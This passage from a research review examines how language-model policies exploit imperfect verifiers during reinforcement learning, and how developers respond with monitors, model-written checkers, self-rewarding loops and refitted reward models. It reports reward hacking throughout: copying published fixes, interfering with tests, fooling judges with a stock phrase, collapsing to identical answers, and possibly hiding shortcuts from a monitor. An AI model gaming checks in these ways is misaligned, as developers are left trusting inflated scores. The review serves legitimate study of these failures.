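Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers by hand, so their experiment shows what can happen but not how often. Results with real checkers are mixed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied policies trained on programming exercises whose tests missed many bugs. Gupta and Joshi report that the incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and that the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

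The averages hide some damage, because close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The rest went to programs that stricter tests also rejected, but people who inspected those programs found nothing wrong. The bugs were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify before training by examining 16 sample programs per task. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

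Other fixed checkers have proved easier to exploit. In one logic benchmark, models must find a general rule, but the checker only tests whether the submitted rule labels a list of examples correctly. Some models trained with rewards from such checkers listed the labels without finding any rule, and one did so on up to 74 per cent of hard tasks. Judge models can be easier still to exploit, even when they have an answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 94 per cent of a policy's outputs turned into the same stock opening phrase, which the judge accepted as a correct answer.

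On this evidence, the bugs that tests miss in ordinary exercises behave much like random errors. There may be no single habit that exploits them all, because a bug that escapes one exercise's tests doesn't help a policy pass the next exercise's tests. But if a checker has a flaw that affects how it grades every task, a policy can learn to exploit that flaw and do so on all of them.

A policy must also be able to produce a trigger to exploit it, so stronger policies have more opportunities. On the logic benchmark, shortcuts became more common with more reasoning and longer training. Size alone didn't change the pattern in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, where a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model plateaued or collapsed on the same triggers as the smaller models.

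### Software repairs with and without a monitor

Agents that fix software have more ways to exploit a test than models that write short programs, because they can explore files, run commands and sometimes reach the internet. Some copy the published fix, and others interfere with the tests. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes these shortcuts from badly designed tasks and tries a different remedy for each.

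To filter out badly designed tasks, the Qwen Team built a judge that inspects the project and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Training on the tasks that passed improved results on two coding benchmarks and made little difference on a third. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely than others to be faulty, so a model's failure to solve a task doesn't necessarily mean the task is hard.

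To prevent shortcuts, the team first removed later versions of the code from each project's history and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. Most of the suspicious behaviours that remained no longer helped, since agents that used them passed the tests less often than average. The clearest exception was retrieving a published solution. Agents did this in only 4.3 per cent of attempts, but 72.3 per cent of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0 per cent overall. Attempts in which agents looked up fixes outside the project also passed slightly more often than average, at 61.7 per cent.

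The team then added a monitor to the training of a Qwen-Turbo model. The monitor examined the full record of each attempt, including commands, network use and edited files, and reduced the reward for attempts that matched a list of suspicious patterns. Another agent regularly reviewed new attempts and added the shortcuts it found to the list. A later section discusses the team's wider claim that verifiers must keep changing in this way.

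| Average over three benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The paper's introduction credits this change to the task filter and the monitor together, but the two runs differ only in the monitor. The team tested the filter separately, on a different version of the model.

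The bottom row of the table shows why a developer might not notice the problem. On the tests alone, the monitored model scored almost 8 points lower than the unmonitored one. During the unmonitored run, the share of attempts that passed could keep rising while the share that passed without a shortcut fell sharply. This resembles the pattern Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models, where the proxy reward rose while the true reward fell.

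The improvement is hard to measure exactly because the same monitor both reduced the reward and classified attempts as shortcuts. If the policy had only learned to hide its shortcuts, attempts would have moved from the second row of the table to the first, and the total would have stayed at about 69 per cent. The total fell to 61 per cent, which suggests that the policy gave up at least some shortcuts and couldn't replace them all with genuine repairs. An independent review of the unflagged attempts would show how many of the 60.53 per cent were genuine.

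### Can models write reliable tests?

A program that checks one task usually can't check another, so developers who want to train on millions of tasks would like models to write the checks. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 222 tasks that involved calling software tools, changing records in a simulated company or app, or repairing code. For each task, a model received the same instructions and environment as an agent solving the task, and wrote a program meant to accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

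All 19 models wrote checks that were too strict. Depending on the model, the checks accepted between 21.1 and 70.2 per cent of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2 and 96.3 per cent of invalid ones. The benchmark's main score is the sum of these two rates minus 100, or J as a percentage. GPT-6-astra had the highest score in the common set-up, at 62.1.

That average is a poor guide to how the checks would perform in training, because most of the false rejections came from checks that rejected everything. In the records of nine models, such checks accounted for 88 to 96 per cent of all rejected valid solutions, so the other checks must be considerably better than the average suggests. About a third of the checks in a separate batch written by GPT-6-astra also rejected everything. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing about a task from such a check, but it isn't harmed either.

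False positives are rarer but could do more damage. GPT-6-astra's checks accepted 7.4 per cent of the deliberate attacks. If the same attack worked on many tasks, a policy in training might discover it, and then the low initial rate would offer little protection. GPT-5.6-sol's checks accepted only 0.8 per cent of attacks, but they accepted only 56.8 per cent of valid solutions.

The models could try out their checks before submitting them, and Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checks to see why this hadn't helped. In one banking task, the check's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup. All nine valid solutions in the hidden cases used that lookup, so the check rejected them. The model's own trial solution didn't use it, so the trial didn't reveal the mistake. In half of the 16 cases, the trial solutions shared the check's mistaken assumption, and in the other half, the model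 never got a valid solution to pass. Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort hardly changed its overall score, and the model often ran out of trial runs before it finished testing.

Professionally built checks in the same study tended to make the opposite error. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because the official checks were defective. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

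Better instructions can make model-written checks more reliable. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, which gives an ordinary coding agent a list of the evidence that will be available to the finished check, a searchable library of 19,603 professional rules, and nine principles for writing checks, such as judging the outcome rather than the method. They measured agreement with official verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting a missing verdict as an error. On a set of customer-service tasks, Veritas scored 0.79, while seven ordinary coding agents using the same model scored between 0.16 and 0.73.

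The principles mattered most. Without them, the score on customer-service tasks dropped from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 the same agent scored with no additions. The agent used the extra information to write extra requirements, so it rejected more correct work. Veritas also did not help every model. GPT-5.6-sol wrote better checks with its developer's own software than with Veritas on all three test-based benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare them.

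Veritas still wrote checks that were too strict. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, its checks accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions. Developers could catch many of these failures by running each check on a solution they know to be correct, but new tasks often don't come with one. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained a policy against Veritas's checks, so it isn't known whether a policy would learn to produce wrong solutions that the checks accept.

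## Letting the model judge its own outputs

Veritas and similar systems keep the verifier separate from the policy. Because a frozen reward model cannot improve during training, Yuan and colleagues had the policy score its own outputs, so that training could improve both its answers and its judgments.

### The self-rewarding loop

The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, and trained it on two small sets of examples: 3,200 human-written answers to teach it to follow instructions, and 1,630 written assessments to teach it to judge answers. An early version of the model wrote the assessments, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked answers in the same order as human raters had.

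Each round of self-rewarding training then had five steps.

1. A fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every answer out of 5, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.
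5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, trained the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

The new model then started the next round. The paper reports three iterations, but the first trained only on the original examples, so the model learned from its own scores twice, using 3,964 pairs and then 6,942.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
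|---|---|---|
| Trained on human answers only | – | 65.1% |
| Iteration 1: judging examples added | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| Iteration 2: first self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Iteration 3: second self-rewarding round | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The model's answers improved much more than its judging. Training on examples based on human rankings raised its agreement with human rankings by 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarding rounds added only 3.0 more. The judging test used only human-written answers, so it can't show whether the model could still judge its own answers accurately as they improved.

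The win rates came from GPT-4's judgements, and the average answer more than doubled in length over the three iterations. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length may have raised the win rates. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. The method hardly improved mathematics, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent between the first and third iterations. They concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

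Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found reason to doubt the model's judgements of its own outputs. They repeated the method with the smaller Mistral-7B and compared its written judgements with a second signal, the preferences implied by how DPO had changed the probability of each answer. The two signals disagreed on 48 to 52 per cent of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance. One signal must be wrong whenever they disagree, so at least one of them was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs or more. Training only on pairs where the signals agreed, with a penalty for disagreement, improved the results, but two signals from the same model can also agree on a mistake.

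### When self-judgement adds information

A model that grades itself gets no new facts about the task. It can still improve if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap.

Suppose a model writes a correct patch for a leap-day billing bug in 40 per cent of attempts. When it judges its own patches, it accepts 70 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the incorrect ones. About 54 per cent of the accepted patches are then correct, so training on them can help. If it instead accepts 60 per cent of both correct and incorrect patches, only 40 per cent of the accepted patches are correct, the same share as before it judged them, so its judgments give it nothing to learn from.

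The gap can also close during training. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts are bad patches, and the first judge catches 36 and misses 24. If training removes only the kinds of mistake the judge catches, it will accept all the bad patches that remain. Its ability to judge hasn't changed, but its true negative rate on the model's current outputs has fallen to zero.

Self-judgement works best where checking is much easier than solving. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination takes search, but checking one takes only arithmetic. Two small Qwen3 models did much better when trained on their own verdicts than when trained on their own confidence. The accuracy of the verdicts fell around step 200, apparently because the policy was exploiting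 them, but then partly recovered, and the true reward kept rising.

### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer what they call the first rigorous guarantee for repeated self-rewarding in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. Their model's reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that response, rather than a written assessment, so it learns to prefer responses it already gives high probability.

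The theorem limits how often the final model is unsure of its own favourite response, meaning that it gives that response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here n is the number of pairs per round and T is the number of rounds. κ measures the starting model's uncertainty as the average of one divided by the probability of its most likely response. c is the lowest probability that the model in any round gives its most likely response to any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. The proof assumes that c and γ are above zero, that the KL penalty has a suitable strength, and that training can represent the ideal result of each update.

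Each extra round shrinks the term containing κ, by a factor of about 3.3 with 10,000 pairs and c = 0.01. Fu and colleagues infer that self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. But their definition of c includes the starting model, so an uncertain start also makes 1/√c large, and extra rounds do not shrink that term. Because √κ can never exceed 1/√c, the term that shrinks is never the larger of the two.

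The formula is also unhelpful for long responses. If a model gives each of the 200 word fragments in its most probable response a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. With c that small and 10,000 pairs, the formula gives a limit far above 1, so it rules nothing out.

Most importantly, the guarantee doesn't cover correctness. A model that is almost certain of a wrong answer to every question satisfies it perfectly. The theorem describes how a model becomes confident in its answers, and it doesn't cover judges like the one in Yuan's experiment, which might identify an answer as bad even when the model gives it high probability.

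### Votes and confidence as rewards

Many researchers have tried simpler forms of self-reward on mathematics. Majority voting samples several solutions and rewards those with the most common final answer. Confidence rewards favour responses that the model gives a high probability or generates with little uncertainty.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding answers that matched the majority among 32 of its own solutions. On two sets of problems, the model's best results roughly matched those from training with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its performance reached 75 per cent of that achieved with the key, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, it was writing near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This earns the maximum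 reward because identical answers always match the majority.

Contamination may again explain some of the early gains, since Gupta and Joshi warn that it also affects this model's results on AIME 2024, one of the three test sets.

He et al. saw the same rise and fall in a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, with five kinds of self-generated reward. Changing the training settings mostly affected when the decline began, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, while rewarding low uncertainty at each word led to repetition. Majority voting declined more slowly. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the majority-vote runs, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

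A model can lose the ability to solve some problems even as its average accuracy stays flat or rises. Gupta and Joshi also report a study of three models in which majority-vote training had this effect. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 per cent.

### Errors that most samples share

If a model makes one particular mistake more often than it gives the right answer, a vote among its own samples becomes less reliable as the number of samples grows, as does a vote among misled raters. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time, one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. The right answer gets more votes than the common mistake about 20 per cent of the time with 8 samples, but only about 3 per cent of the time with 64.

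Training then makes the most common answer more common. He et al. show that if the policy fully optimised each round's votes under a KL penalty of strength β, the odds of that answer would be multiplied by e^(1/β) every round, whether it was right or wrong. With a β of 1, its share of samples would rise from 40 per cent to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent. Real updates are smaller, but repeating them still converges on the answer that was most common at the start, provided that no other answer overtakes it.

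A model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence in its own answers. In 22 cases the model only became surer of the answer it had started with, and in the other three its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Wrong majority answers do less harm early in training, when most rewards can still be correct. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37 per cent of majority answers were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. Suppose eight solutions are all wrong and only two share an answer. The vote wrongly rewards those two but correctly gives the other six no reward, so 75 per cent of the rewards are correct. If training then makes all eight solutions give that shared answer, every reward is wrong. This is one way reward accuracy can fall while the proxy reward rises.

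### Why small training sets are safer

He and colleagues trained the same model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model exploited its reward with 512 or more. They also trained it on 32 problems for which almost every initial majority answer was wrong, and it still improved on other mathematics tests. It can't have learned those correct answers from the votes, so the training probably strengthened useful reasoning habits, as Lv and colleagues inferred from their experiments with noisy rewards.

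*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the effect of set size with a simple model of yes-or-no problems. Each problem has its own parameter, and all the problems share one more that pushes every answer in the same direction, such as towards "yes". When there are many problems, each problem's own parameter receives only a small part of the training, while the shared parameter receives a signal from every problem. The model settles on separate answers to a small set before any shared bias can grow, but its answers to a large set stay uncertain for longer, which gives a chance bias time to take over.

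In Ding's simulations, collapse began when the number of problems exceeded roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ²G)

where λ is the influence of the shared parameter and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If the model begins with a 62 per cent preference on each problem, G is about 0.51. With a made-up λ of 0.1, collapse would then begin at around 500 problems, and doubling λ would cut this to about 125.

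Ding also trained a small neural network and found that removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely. But networks collapsed more often than the theory predicted, and nobody has measured λ in a large language model. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why a threshold should exist than for predicting where it is.

### Occasional outside checks

Stopping training in time takes very little outside information. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 per cent of the DAPO problems with their correct answers, and accuracy on these showed when to stop. They also tried taking the majority answers from the starting model and keeping them fixed. This made training more stable and worked about as well as updating them during training, which is evidence against the idea that a judge works better if it changes along with the policy.

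Outside checks can also correct the rewards themselves. Gupta and Joshi report three experiments that test this. In the first, the system checked each majority answer with a proof in Lean. Across nine benchmarks, the resulting models did about as well as models trained with the answer key (35.40 against 35.56 on average for one of them), even though the Lean check, as mentioned earlier, let some wrong answers through.

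In another experiment, researchers obtained correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems. This prevented collapse when they targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. A plausible reason is that random selection wastes labels on problems where the vote is already right.

In the third experiment, only 25 to 39 per cent of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Giving accepted answers extra weight in the vote still beat majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding rejected answers made results worse. A weak verifier can tip a close vote towards the right answer, but it may also reject the right answer, which discarding then removes from the vote.

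### Learning to judge from reference solutions

Outside information can improve the judge as well as the rewards. A model that misses the flaw in a solution can often find it when shown a correct solution for comparison. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) used this difference to train a verifier. One copy of the model criticised an attempt after seeing the reference solution, and another copy learned to produce the same criticism without seeing it. The second copy was also rewarded for correct verdicts. After training, it could check attempts at new problems that had no reference solution.

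Wu and Raghunathan tested the method with Qwen3-8B, which revised its solutions over up to 20 rounds of criticism. On hard mathematics problems, final accuracy was 27.4 per cent with the trained verifier and 20.6 per cent with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, the figures were 21.0 and 2.1 per cent. The untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy barely changed, a problem that was much less pronounced with the trained verifier.

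They then trained the solver to use the verifier's criticism, rewarding it when its final answer matched the answer key. Its first attempts improved too, from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent accuracy on the hard mathematics problems, whereas more of the usual reinforcement learning brought no gain. Most of this improvement did not depend on the trained verifier. Averaged over both difficulty levels, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7 to 31.2 per cent with the trained verifier, and to 29.8 per cent when the solver used its own untrained criticism. The solver that criticised itself saw no reference solutions, but its rewards still depended on the answer key.

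The method therefore needs problems that someone has already solved, at least for training. Wu and Raghunathan also froze the verifier while they trained the solver, and ran only one round. They suggest alternating between the two, so that a better solver makes mistakes that are harder to detect and the next verifier learns from them. They haven't tested whether the verifier would keep pace with the solver over many rounds.

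## Updating the verifier as the policy improves

Wu and Raghunathan kept their verifier fixed while they trained the solver. Developers can instead keep the verifier separate from the solver and update it during training. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents persistently exploited a reward model only when the researchers froze it, which suggests that new comparisons had been correcting its errors.

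The usual loop has four steps.

1. Train the policy against the current verifier until the true reward stops rising.
2. Collect fresh judgements of the policy's current outputs from people or another trusted source.
3. Refit the verifier on those judgements.
4. Continue training against the refitted verifier, and repeat.

The reward model in the earlier example gave a point for every extra word. Once the policy writes 1,000-word answers, raters can mark them down, and the refitted model can learn that extra length eventually hurts. This works only if the raters judge the new answers correctly. It also requires some measure of true reward, or nobody will know when to stop training the policy and refit the reward model.

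### Four rounds of fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this loop for four rounds. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of human raters. It had 7 billion parameters and labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had at most 160 million. Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds, but some remained after the fourth, and most versions of the method gained little after the third.

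Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of choosing data for each new reward model. This is probably because a reward model fitted only to the latest outputs can stop penalising earlier mistakes, which lets the policy return to them. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option, although it discards the previous round's training. Even with a refitted reward model, policies that carried on from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had already overoptimised.

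### Learning from a scarce expert

Wolf and colleagues could label as many outputs as they liked. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how far the loop could stretch a limited supply of expert judgements on two tasks that no program can check.

In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on a suggested topic. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert on stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on plans; each was stronger than the model it judged. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored it out of 100. The proxy that gave rewards during training was built from the same model as the policy.

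Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They measured every other method by the share of that gain it achieved, which is called the performance gap recovered.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
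| No learning | 8% | 39% |
| New grading prompts | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on expert critiques and scores | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The unrefined proxy therefore added about 3 points for stories and 7 for plans. Even these figures overstate the proxy's value, because Ye and Benton had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before its score fell. A developer without such checks would probably have trained for too long.

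### Why later prompt updates did little

The easiest way to update a judge model is to change its instructions. Ye and Benton showed the expert model ten outputs, with its own and the proxy's assessments of each, and asked it to write a rubric that would bring the proxy's scores closer to its own. For the story task, they generated 20 rubrics, compared the proxy's scores under each with the expert's on 800 other stories, and averaged the scores from the three rubrics that matched best. They then trained the policy 50 steps at a time, had the expert grade 100 outputs after each block, and generated new rubrics if the expert's scores had clearly fallen.

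Almost all the improvement came right after the first update. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the original prompt. In later rounds of story writing, the proxy gave nearly full marks even with a new rubric, which left few differences in reward for the policy to learn from. The new rubrics also agreed less with the expert than the first ones had.

Ye and Benton think that a proxy's judgement becomes harder to correct by prompting once a policy has optimised against it. This makes sense, because telling the proxy in a rubric to penalise clichés doesn't make it better at recognising them. By that stage, the policy mostly writes stories whose faults the proxy misses. Examples chosen to be more informative, because the proxy disagreed with the expert on them or scored them inconsistently, worked no better than random ones.

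### Why fine-tuning worked better

Fine-tuning changes the proxy's weights, so it can train the proxy to detect things it previously missed. It needs more data, because training on a small number of expert assessments initially reduced the proxy's agreement with the expert. The smallest budget for stories was 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 training steps. The largest was 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more after every 800 steps.

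To test whether the later updates mattered, Ye and Benton restarted the story policy from scratch against proxies saved at different stages. The proxy fitted only to the original policy's stories couldn't recover the full gap, but those from the second and third rounds could. The later proxies were also fitted to more data, but which stories the expert had graded seems to have mattered as well as how many. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from near the start of training, and the later ones did better only on stories from after several hundred steps.

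The case for repeated updates is weaker for research plans, where further rounds of fine-tuning often failed to bring the proxy closer to the expert. Much of the success there may have come from the first batch of assessments.

### Written feedback and scores

For stories, Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run used. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps every time.

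The researchers trained another proxy using the critiques but not the scores. They showed it a critique, had it write its own assessment, and discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique. They then trained it to produce the remaining assessments without seeing the critiques. This worked as well as training on critiques and scores together, and recovered about 80 per cent of the gap on the smallest budget.

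A score of 62 doesn't show whether the expert disliked the dialogue or the ending, so a proxy trained on scores may learn to predict them from something superficial, such as length. A critique gives reasons that the proxy can apply to stories unlike those in its data. The comparison is slightly confounded, because the proxy trained on scores produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, which may itself have helped. However, Raychev and colleagues found that training with judges that reasoned first usually produced worse story-writing policies.

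### Predicting when a proxy will fail

Expert checks would be cheaper if developers could tell in advance whether a proxy was safe to optimise. Suppose a small training step changes the probability of each output in proportion to its proxy advantage, which is its proxy score minus the average for the same prompt. Then

change in true reward ≈ η × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

where η is the size of the step. Take four stories that the expert scores at 80, 60, 40 and 20. If their proxy advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the average is (80 + 60 − 40 − 20)/4 = 20, and training should help. If the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the average is zero, and training should make no difference.

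A positive correlation between proxy and expert should therefore mean that training helps, but the estimate usually predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. One possible reason is that faults such as incoherence or runaway length can ruin a policy's outputs suddenly, which a formula for small steps doesn't capture. The correlation helped Ye and Benton choose between similar proxies, but it couldn't replace regular expert checks, and measuring it reliably took about 1,000 expert samples.

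### Scarce expertise and missing expertise

In both of Ye and Benton's tasks, the expert was more capable than the policy, and its score defined success. The study therefore tests what to do when good judgements are available but expensive, not what to do when the expert can't assess the work. If Opus 4.5 had overrated plans with a subtle design flaw, a proxy that copied its judgement perfectly would have repeated the mistake, and the result would still have counted as full recovery. Nobody ran the planned experiments to check which plans were good.

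Ye and Benton present the work as a small-scale analogy for human experts who can't read everything a model writes. Even the reduced budgets would be demanding for people, since 3,000 plans at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

### Refitting a judge with human experts

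Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, used human experts to refit a judge for a driving model that explains its decisions. The judge was Claude Opus 5 with a detailed rubric, and a smaller model learned to copy its scores for use in training. A separate evaluator, which compared answers with human-written explanations, stayed fixed. The team consulted the experts when the driving model's progress on this evaluator stalled, or when the judge's rewards rose without a matching improvement.

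The first version of the judge had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on the first set of test cases. On a later set, its correlation was 0.07, which rose to 0.74 after the experts and an AI agent revised the rubric. The later set consisted of harder driving situations, and the team had looked for cases that were difficult for the judge. The drop to 0.07 therefore shows that a judge can be nearly useless on the outputs that matter most for further progress, but not that its accuracy fell that far on the policy's outputs as a whole.

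The policy's score on the fixed evaluator rose from 60.56 to 67.30 with the first judge, then to 70.59 and 71.61 after the judge's first and second revisions. Most of the gain came before the first revision. The team trained every policy from the same starting model with the same budget, so longer training can't explain the later gains. But each judge also selected the training examples, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from more accurate rewards.

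### Reweighting old comparisons

Two other methods update the reward model without asking anyone for new judgements. The first, from *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble the policy's current outputs. For a comparison between responses A and B, the weight is

w = [P_now(A) × P_now(B)] / [P_start(A) × P_start(B)]

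where P_now and P_start are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give each response. If the current policy is twice as likely to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times as much as before. If it is half as likely to write each, the pair counts a quarter as much.

The researchers retrained the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples. They also changed the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its state at the latest update rather than to the original model. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries higher than the reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent under standard training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the figure rose from 80.5 to 89.6 per cent.

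Updating the reward model's weights may account for little of the improvement. In a single-run comparison, standard training had a win rate of 59.6 per cent and the full method 71.7 per cent. Moving the reference point for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model achieved 67.5 per cent.

The researchers also compressed the weights heavily to stop a few pairs from dominating. Under their settings, no pair's weight could rise by more than about 0.2 per cent, and a weight would fall by 10 per cent only if the pair became about 10^46 times less likely. The retrained reward model therefore learned from almost the same mixture of data as the first. The published comparison doesn't include a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would show whether the weighting had any effect.

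Even ideal weights can't add information that the old comparisons lack. If none of them includes a 1,000-word answer, the reward model can't learn from them how to judge one. Consistent with this, win rates in a longer run levelled off, at 74.4 per cent in the fourth round and 74.9 per cent in the fifth.

### Training each model on the other's progress

The second method creates new comparisons without anyone judging them. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first trained a policy on the reward model's preferences. They then had the old and new policies answer the same prompts, assumed the new policy's answers were better, and trained the reward model to prefer them. They used the updated reward model in the next round of policy training.

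They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4 as the judge on two benchmarks of chat and problem solving.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Three rounds with a frozen reward model | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Two rounds with the reward model updated in between | 54.1% | 38.4% |

The reward model also improved. Its average score on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0, entirely because of better results on reasoning. It also worked better for training a different policy, so it had not simply adapted to the habits of one. Mistral-7B had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 46.8 per cent when Shi and colleagues trained it with the updated reward model, compared with 42.0 per cent with the original.

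The method works only if the new answers are better. Suppose the reward model gives slightly higher scores to tidy-looking patches for the leap-day billing bug. Training makes the policy's patches tidier, and the method labels them as improvements even if they are no more correct. The reward model then learns to score tidiness even higher.

As safeguards, the method keeps the version of the policy whose answers most often beat the old ones and drops comparisons in which the old answer seems clearly better. But both safeguards rely on the existing reward model's judgments, so they can't catch errors it has already learned. Shi and colleagues warn that the method may overoptimise if it runs without limit. The result in the table involved only one update of the reward model, too few to show whether this happens.

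### Must the verifier keep changing?

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team goes further and claims that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as a policy's capability keeps growing. On this view, developers must keep improving the verifier as long as they keep improving the model.

The team's closest evidence comes from its monitor for shortcuts in software repairs, which it kept updating during training. But the team compared this monitor only with having no monitor, and not with a monitor that used a fixed list, so the experiment can't show that the updates were necessary.

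In another experiment, the team revised the instructions of a judge that inspects entire codebases five times to correct faults such as approving code without running it. The share of tasks on which the judge picked the best of up to four attempts rose from 57.9 per cent with the first revision to 67.4 per cent with the fourth, then dropped to 59.6 per cent when the team added more detailed rules. The revisions addressed weaknesses that the judge had from the start, and the set of outputs it judged stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that revising a verifier can improve it or make it worse, but not that a stronger generator had made the older version obsolete.

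The team's work on web pages even offers some support for using a better fixed verifier. Policies trained against judges that looked at code and screenshots learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. Training against a judge that clicked through the running page gave better results, and code length stayed stable.

The paper also appeals to Rice's theorem, under which no program can correctly decide a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. This limit applies to verifiers that change as well as fixed ones. The theorem still allows a fixed verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, provided it may reject some correct ones. A proof checker like Lean works this way, and a stronger policy can't make it accept an invalid proof unless the checker has a bug.

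A learned judge, or a test with a flaw that recurs across tasks, will often need updating once the policy produces outputs that the verifier's designers didn't anticipate. This is better supported than the claim that every verifier needs updating as the policy improves, which is too strong. How often a verifier needs updating probably depends on how much of the task it leaves unchecked.

### When both models drift

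Updating the verifier creates a risk that a frozen one doesn't have. If the verifier learns from the policy's outputs without independent judgements, the two can converge on the same mistakes. In the example of the tidy patches, the proxy reward and the reward model's confidence rise in every round, so the training records look healthy even though the billing bug remains.

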